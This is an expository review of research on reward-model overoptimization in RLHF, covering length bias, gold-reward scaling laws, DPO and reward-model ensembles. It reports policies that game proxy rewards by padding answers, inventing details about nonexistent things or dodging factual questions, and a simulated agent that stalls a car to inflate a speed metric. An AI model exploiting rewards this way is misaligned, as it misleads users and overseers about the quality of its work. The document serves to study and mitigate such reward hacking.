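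For this reason, Fein and colleagues require only that length not lead a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer. A model can reasonably score a padded solution below a short one if both are correct. But the AllenAI model preferred an incorrect solution to the correct one 44% of the time when the correct solution was padded, and 19% of the time when it wasn't. Some of that difference could come from mistakes that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct introduced while rewriting, so the figures may overstate the penalty for length itself.

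Another part of the correlation comes from differences between prompts, which don't push a policy to write more. In the open-ended test by Fein and colleagues, the correlation between length and reward had an average absolute value of 0.32 with all prompts pooled, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. An existing correction for length bias reduced the first figure to 0.04 but left the second at 0.12, so it didn't remove the correlation that a policy can exploit.

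The covariance rule shows how much a given correlation should matter. Let $s$ be an answer's length and $r$ its score, and suppose that both follow a normal distribution among the base policy's answers to a prompt. Length then changes by $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)$, and each extra unit of length goes along with $\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$ of extra score. The total gain in score is $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$, so the share of the gain that comes with length is

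$$\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)\cdot\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)/\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(r)} = \mathrm{Corr}(s,r)^2.$$

When longer answers are also better, this share is an upper limit on the shortcut's contribution, because it also includes useful detail that makes answers longer. A correlation of 0.17 gives a share of 3%, and the other correlations in the table give less than 2%. If training followed the rule, these reward models would put little pressure on a policy like Llama-3.2-1B to change the length of its answers. However, an average correlation near zero can hide strong positive correlations on some prompts and negative ones on others.

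### From a mild preference to much longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found far larger correlations when it traced length from the preference data to the trained policy. It used three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write a better and a worse reply. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then a policy. Every model started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama.

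To separate the effect of length from everything else, they sorted answers from before and after the policy's training into bins 20 tokens wide. They calculated the change in average score within each bin, then averaged these changes across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. The result is the gain in reward at a fixed length. The rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
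|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Length-score correlation within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain left at fixed length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Reward gain that came with length | 98.0% | 46.6% | 72.8% |
| Share predicted by the squared correlation | 52% | 30% | 45% |
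| Gain that came with length, stronger KL penalty | 84.9% | 43.5% | 80.9% |

Length bias grew first in the reward model. For WebGPT, the correlation between length and score was 0.72. If both are roughly normal, the longer of two answers gets the higher score about 76% of the time, whereas labelers preferred the longer answer in only 56% of pairs. The same calculation gives 69% for Stack and 73% for RLCD, compared with 60% and 63% in the preference data. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the labelers' choices 61.5% of the time, about six points more often than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

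Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking how confident the reward model was about each training pair. On most pairs, it barely favored either answer. It became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was labeled better, and when it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. The model may therefore have learned to favor longer answers from a relatively small set of easy pairs, then applied that rule to the rest. One would expect this from networks that rely on simple features even when those features predict the label less well.

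Training the policy then seems to have enlarged the bias again. In all three datasets, length accounted for 1.5 to 1.9 times the share of the gain that the squared correlation predicts. Differences in availability can't easily explain this, because the correlations come from generated answers to the same prompt and already reflect how much those answers vary in length. The reason may be that gradient updates strengthen behaviors that work on every prompt, such as writing more, sooner than they improve the content.

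The comparison is rough because real lengths and scores aren't exactly normal, and each bin mixes answers to different prompts. For WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after training also barely overlap, so few bins contain many answers from both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on policies they trained with three times the KL penalty, which kept more of the answers at comparable lengths. Length still accounted for more of the gain than predicted in every dataset, so I doubt the overlap problem explains the whole excess.

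Stack had the smallest share from length, likely because its base policy's answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

Changing the reward model's training comparisons affected answer length more than changing the policy's training. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the base policy, and simulated annotators preferred its answers to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same balancing left the correlation at 0.62, so it doesn't always remove the bias. Changes to the policy's training, such as a stronger KL penalty, usually slowed the growth in length, but the answers were still longer than the base policy's.

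Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with no learned reward at all. The score depended only on how close an answer came to a target length $L$:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

Simulated annotators, which are language models prompted to judge like people, preferred this policy's answers to the base policy's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The corresponding rates for ordinary RLHF were 58%, 58% and 63%.

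A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators could explain only part of the length-trained policy's win rate. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the base policy gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained on length won 56% with 118 tokens. Without a KL penalty, the length-trained policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy lengthens its answers by describing more. A policy that follows a shortcut can therefore improve in other ways too, if the least penalized way to produce more of the feature is also useful.

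### Length bias without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the best possible policy. With $\lambda$ for the penalty coefficient, the formula implies

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Developers can then train the policy directly on the human comparisons, and the first term acts as an implicit reward.

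*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts. It used policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the KL penalty, and GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the base policy. With weak penalties, most runs did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

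The researchers also measured how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for the smallest policy than for the larger ones, and more when the policy had to stay close to the base policy. Tightly constrained policies changed less overall, so they didn't necessarily write the longest answers, even though length accounted for a larger share of their change.

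The normal example doesn't predict this pattern, because in it the share that comes with length is the same at every strength of optimization. The pattern fits better with the idea that policies pick up simple habits first. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize something similar, that a policy with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies on simpler features.

Correcting for length did not stop overoptimization. Length-corrected DPO won more often when the evaluation adjusted for length, but its win rate still fell at larger KL divergences, and it did worse than ordinary DPO at small ones. Length was therefore only one source of overoptimization in these policies.

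Rafailov and colleagues say the wider problem arises because the comparisons cover only a small share of possible answers. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest when the policy raises or lowers the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. It can do this by splitting all its probability between A and B, or by giving almost all of it to C, which nobody has judged.

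These results show that a policy can overoptimize, and can go from mild preferences to strong reliance on length, without a second model to exploit. They don't show whether a second stage adds to the effect. Testing that would require training a policy with one stage and with two on the same comparisons, then measuring how much longer its answers become in each case. The excess in the data from Singhal and colleagues suggests that the second stage can make a difference.

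### Whether better reward models give less biased policies

If policies inherit their style from reward models, a reward model that favors substance should produce a policy that depends less on style. Liu and colleagues tested this with four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different dataset. The series' developers had used each reward model to train a policy, with the same settings for all four. Liu's team measured each reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard chat comparisons, and how much each policy's score on a chat benchmark changed after adjusting for length and Markdown.

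Policies depended less on style when their reward models had higher Hard accuracy. This is the expected direction, but the comparison covers only four models. Even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24. Liu and colleagues show the relationship in a chart but don't report a correlation.

In a separate comparison with performance on math, code and safety tasks, the correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. Those p-values correspond to about twelve data points, which suggests that each of the four models was counted three times, once per type of task. If so, the true uncertainty is larger than the p-values imply.

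In a newer comparison from 2026, Shinoda and colleagues had each reward model pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on these choices with DPO. The table gives the average length in characters of the policies' answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench length gap (points) | RM-Bench gap, Easy minus Hard (points) | Llama, from 1,968 | Gemma, from 1,507 |
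|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2B | 0.6 | 41.0 | 2,193 (+11%) | 1,779 (+18%) |
| FsfairX | 17.2 | 38.6 | 2,368 (+20%) | 1,931 (+28%) |
| INF, 70B | 1.0 | 40.4 | 2,201 (+12%) | 1,919 (+27%) |

Both policies wrote their longest answers with FsfairX, the reward model with by far the largest length gap on RewardBench. The other two reward models had almost no length gap, but the policies also wrote longer answers with them. The size of the increase depended heavily on the policy: the INF model lengthened Gemma's answers by 27% and Llama's by only 12%. Gemma's answers started out shorter, so they may have had more room for useful additions. Three reward models and two policies are too few to establish these patterns, and some of the extra length may have improved the answers.

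Shinoda and colleagues also tried to remove the reward models' style biases by holding constant the activations of the fewer than 2% of neurons that tracked those biases most closely. This changed accuracy on the Hard comparisons by about two points for GRM and less than one for FsfairX, and the policies' answers stayed within 3% of their previous lengths. Subtracting a length penalty from the scores shortened the answers much more, but such a penalty can also move a policy toward a different shortcut.

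## Experiments with a known gold reward

Tracking overoptimization with human judges would be expensive, because they would have to judge a policy's answers at many points during training, and the differences are so small that each point takes many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model, whose score served as the gold reward. They could then calculate the gold reward of any answer and see where it stopped rising with the proxy reward.

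### A reward model in place of the labelers

The gold reward came from the InstructGPT reward model, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of answers and always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as better. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

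One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred answers, it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose smoothly and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the proxy reward kept rising.

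### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the gold reward. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain over the base policy is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. $a$ sets how fast gold reward rises, and $b$ sets how fast the gain shrinks. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

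Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$, with height $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, with height $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

Gao and colleagues show their coefficients only in graphs, so the following numbers are illustrative. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws and gains one standard deviation of gold reward. The gain falls to 0.66 at 60,000 draws, and at 16 nats, or 24 million draws, the selected answers are no better than the base policy's. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.24$, reinforcement learning peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.08, which falls to zero at 148 nats.

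In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. A modest drop in $b$ has a large effect. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 to 55 nats and raises the gain from 1.08 to 1.48.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor scale for comparing them. At equal KL, a trained policy has been optimized less, so the comparison can miss a bias that training adds. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

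A KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. With the penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Noise and learned correlations

Part of the gap between the two rewards comes from noise. Suppose that an answer's proxy score is its gold reward $X$ plus an unrelated error $Z$. Picking high scores then picks lucky errors along with good answers. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

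$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big).$$

The fraction is the slope of the regression line of gold on proxy reward. Its numerator is the covariance of the gold reward $X$ with the proxy reward $X + Z$, which equals $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ because the error $Z$ is uncorrelated with $X$. If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, the fraction is two thirds, so answers with a proxy reward 3 points above the mean have a gold reward only 2 points above the mean on average.

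The fraction is always positive, so with this kind of noise gold reward keeps rising with proxy reward, but more slowly. Heavy-tailed noise could make gold reward fall, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of such noise in the reward models they tested.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from correlations that hold in the training data but fail outside it. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learns that longer is better without limit. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in those comparisons, and at that point extra length no longer helps. In other experiments with the same setup, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

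A learned correlation like this is a shortcut. Noise isn't, because it doesn't belong to any feature that the policy could learn to produce.

A small calculation shows how such a shortcut can produce the best-of-n curve. In the earlier example with two normally distributed features, quality never rose and then fell. Now suppose that quality depends on length, with an ideal somewhere above the base policy's average. Average length again grows by $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)$, and an optimization strength of $\beta$ costs $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)/2$ nats. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

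$$\Delta s = \sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{Corr}(s,r)\,\sigma_s\, d.$$

If the base policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and length has a correlation of 0.6 with the score, then average length grows by about 42 words for each unit of $d$. If gold reward falls with the square of the distance from an ideal length of 285 words, its gain has exactly the form $d(a - bd)$ and peaks at 4 nats. At 16 nats, the answers average 370 words and are no better than the base policy's.

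The peak also depends on availability. If the base policy's answers varied twice as much in length, with the same correlation, the gold reward would peak at 1 nat instead of 4.

This calculation only shows that a shortcut could have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues didn't identify the features involved, and they point out that some shortcuts would look like noise in their curves. For example, if informative answers are longer and better, but length itself does nothing, a reward model that scores length will select some long but uninformative answers. Gold reward then rises more slowly than proxy reward without necessarily falling. Shortcuts can therefore be present even when gold reward rises, although a fall is good evidence of one.

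Errors in the labels can make the fall in gold reward worse because a reward model trained on them learns worse rules, whereas independent noise in the scores can't cause the fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also used a known gold reward and found that best-of-n overoptimized more visibly when the proxy was trained on noisier labels or less data.

### Whether a stronger policy exploits more

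To test whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's mistakes sooner, Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same size. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The results were similar with a much larger proxy.

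This counts against the view that stronger policies exploit more, and the length example suggests why they might not. Exploitation in that example depends on how much the base policy's answers vary in length, which need not change with the policy's size. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned both policies on the same human-written answers, and they suggest that the larger one may simply have modeled those answers more accurately.

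Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes from one family of models are weak evidence for a general rule. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, still cite their result as one reason for using a single policy of 410 million parameters.

Earlier experiments outside language had suggested the opposite. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed reward functions in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. In five of the nine, agents that optimized the flawed reward got low true reward. In four of those five, the agents' behavior changed abruptly once their networks passed a certain size.

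In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, and the average commute got longer because the stopped car never arrived.

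Flawed rewards that agree with the true reward most of the time can still fail like this. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the flawed and true rewards were strongly positively correlated, even after training. Larger agents didn't always do worse, though. In the video game, one flawed reward encouraged the agent to survive without shooting, and agents with larger networks survived longer and scored more points.

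The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Pan and colleagues varied network size by factors of a hundred to ten thousand, while Gao and colleagues varied it by a factor of five. Pan's agents also didn't start from a pretrained language model, so a larger network could make a new strategy possible, whereas a language model of 1.2 billion parameters can already write a long answer.

Experiments from 2026 also gave mixed results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. A 4-billion-parameter reward model read two stories and named the better one. One version gave only the verdict, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The gold reward came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on which of two Reddit stories got more votes.

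With the reasoning reward model, larger policies overoptimized after fewer training steps. The two smallest policies reached their highest gold rating near the end of the roughly 460-step run, the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy near step 130. With the reward model that gave only verdicts, larger policies reached higher gold ratings, which did not decline early.

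A larger policy may therefore exploit some reward models sooner than a smaller policy does, but not others. But Raychev and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they measured the early peaks in training steps rather than nats of KL divergence. A larger policy might peak earlier because each step changes it more. Their surviving KL records aren't reliable enough to check this. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, however, the larger policy had moved less from its starting point than the smaller one after the same number of steps.

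In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger policies exploited a flawed reward less often. They trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a hand-written reward that scored only the form of the answer and strongly favored refusing. A separate, much larger model judged that the policy with 2 billion parameters exploited the reward in 42.6% of its answers, compared with 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. Even so, the judge rated 55% of the largest policy's answers worse than the ones that policy gave before reinforcement learning.

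The training algorithm also mattered. Yao and colleagues tried a reward that gave a large bonus for one exact refusal phrase. As the policy grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the exploitation rate fell from 67% to 46% with one algorithm and stayed at 67% to 68% with another.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning on small text-based games widened the gap between visible and hidden reward for models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs that pass flawed tests, and noticed that larger models began to reason explicitly about what the tests check. A policy that can do this might find exploits that its base policy would almost never find by chance. Gao and colleagues expected their formulas to fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate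 the reward model.

These results don't support a simple rule about policy size. Size probably matters most when it lets a larger policy score well in a way smaller ones can't, and less when policies of every size can already produce the shortcut.

A policy might also exploit a reward model more easily if both started from the same pretrained model and so shared its biases. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by pairing Qwen and Llama policies with Qwen and Llama reward models. Reward models scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this bonus existed before any optimization. At 4 nats, the share of the proxy gain that did not appear in gold reward differed by at most about 10 percentage points between same-family and mixed pairs.

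### More comparisons raise the peak slowly

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold rewards, but they couldn't find a simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula for the peak. In their theory, the qualities of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, and nobody can do better than pick the best of those. A policy that moves at most $K$ nats from the base policy also can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together, these limits give

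$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Because of the logarithm, additional comparisons raise the limit slowly. With $p = 1$, the limit is $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. The formula also suggests stopping optimization at roughly $\log(pM)$ nats, because beyond that the comparisons contain no information that could improve the policy further.

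Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and optimized with best-of-n, up to n = 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which is right. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better.

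In this theory, gains can stop for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. It treats each answer's quality as independent of the others', so a reward model has no shared features to rely on, and gold reward levels off because the information runs out. A plateau is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Gold reward falls only if the reward model is wrong about the answers it scores highest, and the theory doesn't explain how that happens.

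Aouad and colleagues also didn't train the policy in these experiments. They sampled all their answers from one policy of 4 billion parameters, then selected or reweighted them. They therefore didn't test the effects of policy size or of habits that gradient updates might strengthen.

Training the reward model on more comparisons can also reduce the spurious share of the proxy gain, meaning the part not matched by a gain in gold reward. With best-of-64, Wang and colleagues found that this share fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Results for policies from three different families were within a few percentage points of these averages, so in this experiment the amount of reward model data mattered much more than the choice of policy.

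### What a gold score leaves out

A gold score can show that a policy has overoptimized without showing how. The curves of Gao and colleagues could look the same whether the policy's answers became too long, too confident or irrelevant. Finding the shortcut requires measuring each feature separately.

Wang and colleagues removed the formatting from trained policies' answers, scored them again, and recorded how much the gap between proxy and gold reward shrank. To measure the effect of length, they compared answers of different lengths that policies from repeated training runs gave to the same prompts. They also asked the policies 300 factual questions and roughly 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

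| Policy and reward model | Proxy gain without gold gain | Part of that linked to formatting | Part of that linked to length | Factual questions unanswered, before → after | Invented details, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen reward model | 41% | 35% | 22% | 10% → 10% | 83% → 97% |
| Llama policy, Qwen reward model | 61% | 8% | 14% | 21% → 10% | 95% → 100% |
| Qwen policy, Llama reward model | 43% | at most 4% | 30% | 10% → 67% | 83% → 17% |
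| Llama policy, Llama reward model | 66% | at most 4% | 22% | 21% → 98% | 95% → 30% |

The first and third rows have nearly the same overall figure, but the policies learned very different behaviors. The policy trained with the Qwen reward model invented details about things that don't exist. The one trained with the Llama reward model stopped answering factual questions and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. The reward models' scores before training partly explain the difference. The Qwen reward model scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, but the Llama reward model did not score them higher when it was given the Qwen policy's answers.

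The share of the spurious gain that came from formatting also depended on the policy. With the same Qwen reward model, it was 35% for the Qwen policy and 8% for the Llama policy. The formatting and length figures can't be added together to explain the whole gain, because they overlap and the length figures are only correlations.

Formatting contributed nothing to the spurious gain under best-of-n, even with 256 draws. In the Qwen pair, it also contributed nothing at step 100 of reinforcement learning and became important only later. This could mean that gradient updates gradually made the policy more likely to use formatting, but reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further from the base policy than best-of-n could.

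The gold model can also have shortcuts, and exploiting any that it shares with the proxy will look like real improvement. For example, if both reward length, a policy that pads its answers raises both scores. Gao and colleagues note that their setup can't capture mismatches between the labels and what people really want. In their riddle example, the answer the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge".

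Newer gold models have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues averaged two Skywork V2 models with 8 billion parameters, which Fein and colleagues found penalize hedging. Such a gold reward could easily undervalue honest uncertainty, so the direct questions about nonexistent things are more informative than the gold score.

In the story-writing experiment, the gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, as did half of the reward models it was meant to assess. In seven of eight comparisons, policies trained with these verdict-only reward models got higher gold ratings than policies trained with reasoning reward models, although the reasoning reward models had agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues caution that the gold model and the verdict-only reward models may share preferences from pretraining.

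In one setting, when the verdict-trained policy reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A different, larger model compared stories from the two kinds of policies and chose the verdict-trained policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. Raychev and colleagues didn't ask human readers to judge the stories.

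## Ensembles of reward models and the errors they share

When two reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one will often score badly with the other. Developers can therefore train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Some errors are specific to one model and come from chance events in training, such as the order in which it saw the comparisons. Averaging the scores removes most of these errors but doesn't reduce the ones that every member shares. If a policy trained against an ensemble still picks up a shortcut, all the members probably reward it.

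### How much averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each of $J$ reward models' scores as true quality plus an error that averages zero over the answers to a prompt. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and two models' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{J}.$$

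Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance only to 0.6 of a single model's, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 0.505, about the same as averaging two independent models.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer then amplifies the error that remains after averaging. If the averaged error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the top score among $K$ answers exceeds that answer's true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average. For 64 answers and reward models whose errors each have standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, this limit is 2.9 points with one model, 1.3 with five independent models, and 2.2 with five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

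Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't detect a shared error from the reward models' scores alone, even by looking for disagreement among them. Suppose five reward models all add 0.3 points for a compliment. Their scores would be the same if compliments really made answers 0.3 points better and all five models were right. To tell these cases apart, developers need outside evidence about quality, such as human judgments or a program that checks the answer.

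### Three ways to combine scores

Developers can also combine the members' scores with rules more cautious than averaging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares averaging with two such rules. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score from any member. Uncertainty-weighted scoring uses the mean score minus $c$ times the variance among the members' scores.

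Suppose five reward models score two answers about why leaves turn red. The accurate answer gets 2.0, 2.2, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.8. A flattering answer that gets the chemistry wrong scores 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 and 0.2, because only the fifth model detects the mistake.

| Rule | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Worst case | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, $c = 0.5$ | 1.99 | 1.79 |

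The mean favors the flattering answer, while the two cautious rules favor the accurate one. But if the fifth model had also missed the mistake and scored the flattering answer at 3.0, all three rules would have favored that answer.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. With $\lambda$ for the KL penalty coefficient, the combined score is

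$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{i=1}^{J} e^{-r_i/\lambda}\right).$$

This is the lowest average score that an adversary could produce by giving more weight to the members with low scores, if each nat of divergence from equal weights added a penalty of $\lambda$ to the average. When $\lambda$ is very large, the formula gives the mean, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero, it gives the worst case. If the scores are normally distributed, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\lambda$, which is uncertainty-weighted scoring with $c = 1/(2\lambda)$.

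That choice of $c$ can produce a badly wrong score when the members' scores aren't normally distributed. With a penalty of 0.01, $c$ would be 50, and the flattering answer would score about −59, although no member scored it below 0.2. The full formula gives it 0.22. The variance estimate is also rough with only five members, and Hahami and colleagues put its typical error at about 71%.

### Early results with five reward models

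Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a version of the gold-reward setup from the previous section. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers then trained five small proxies on the same data, varying only the random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. In half of the experiments, they also flipped 25% of the labels because human labelers disagree at about that rate.

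In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, the ensembles ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Gold reward never fell with the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. Single reward models needed a penalty of 0.2, which also greatly reduced gold reward.

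Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can effectively counter overoptimization. But they measured success mainly by the gold score, which can't show the gold model's own shortcuts or the particular habits a policy picks up.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In another experiment, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and examined the policies' habits directly. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarizing news articles without adding anything false.

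The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they agreed with people's choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26% if they didn't.

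The reward models also differed in how highly they scored the chosen summaries. Picking the best of 64 summaries raised the score by 2.21 points on the reward model used for picking, 1.96 points (89% as much) on models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 points (76%) on models with a different pretraining seed. The percentages were almost the same when picking from only two summaries (90% and 76%).

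The regression formula for noise in the previous section predicts a constant share, so errors peculiar to one model seem to behave like noise here. If so, about 24% of the variation in a model's scores is peculiar to its pretraining and fine-tuning seeds together, and only about 11% to its fine-tuning seed. Averaging five models removes four fifths of the peculiar part, or 19% of the total variation if the models have different pretraining seeds and 9% if they differ only in fine-tuning. The variation that models share is a mixture of real quality and shared errors, which can't be separated using these figures.

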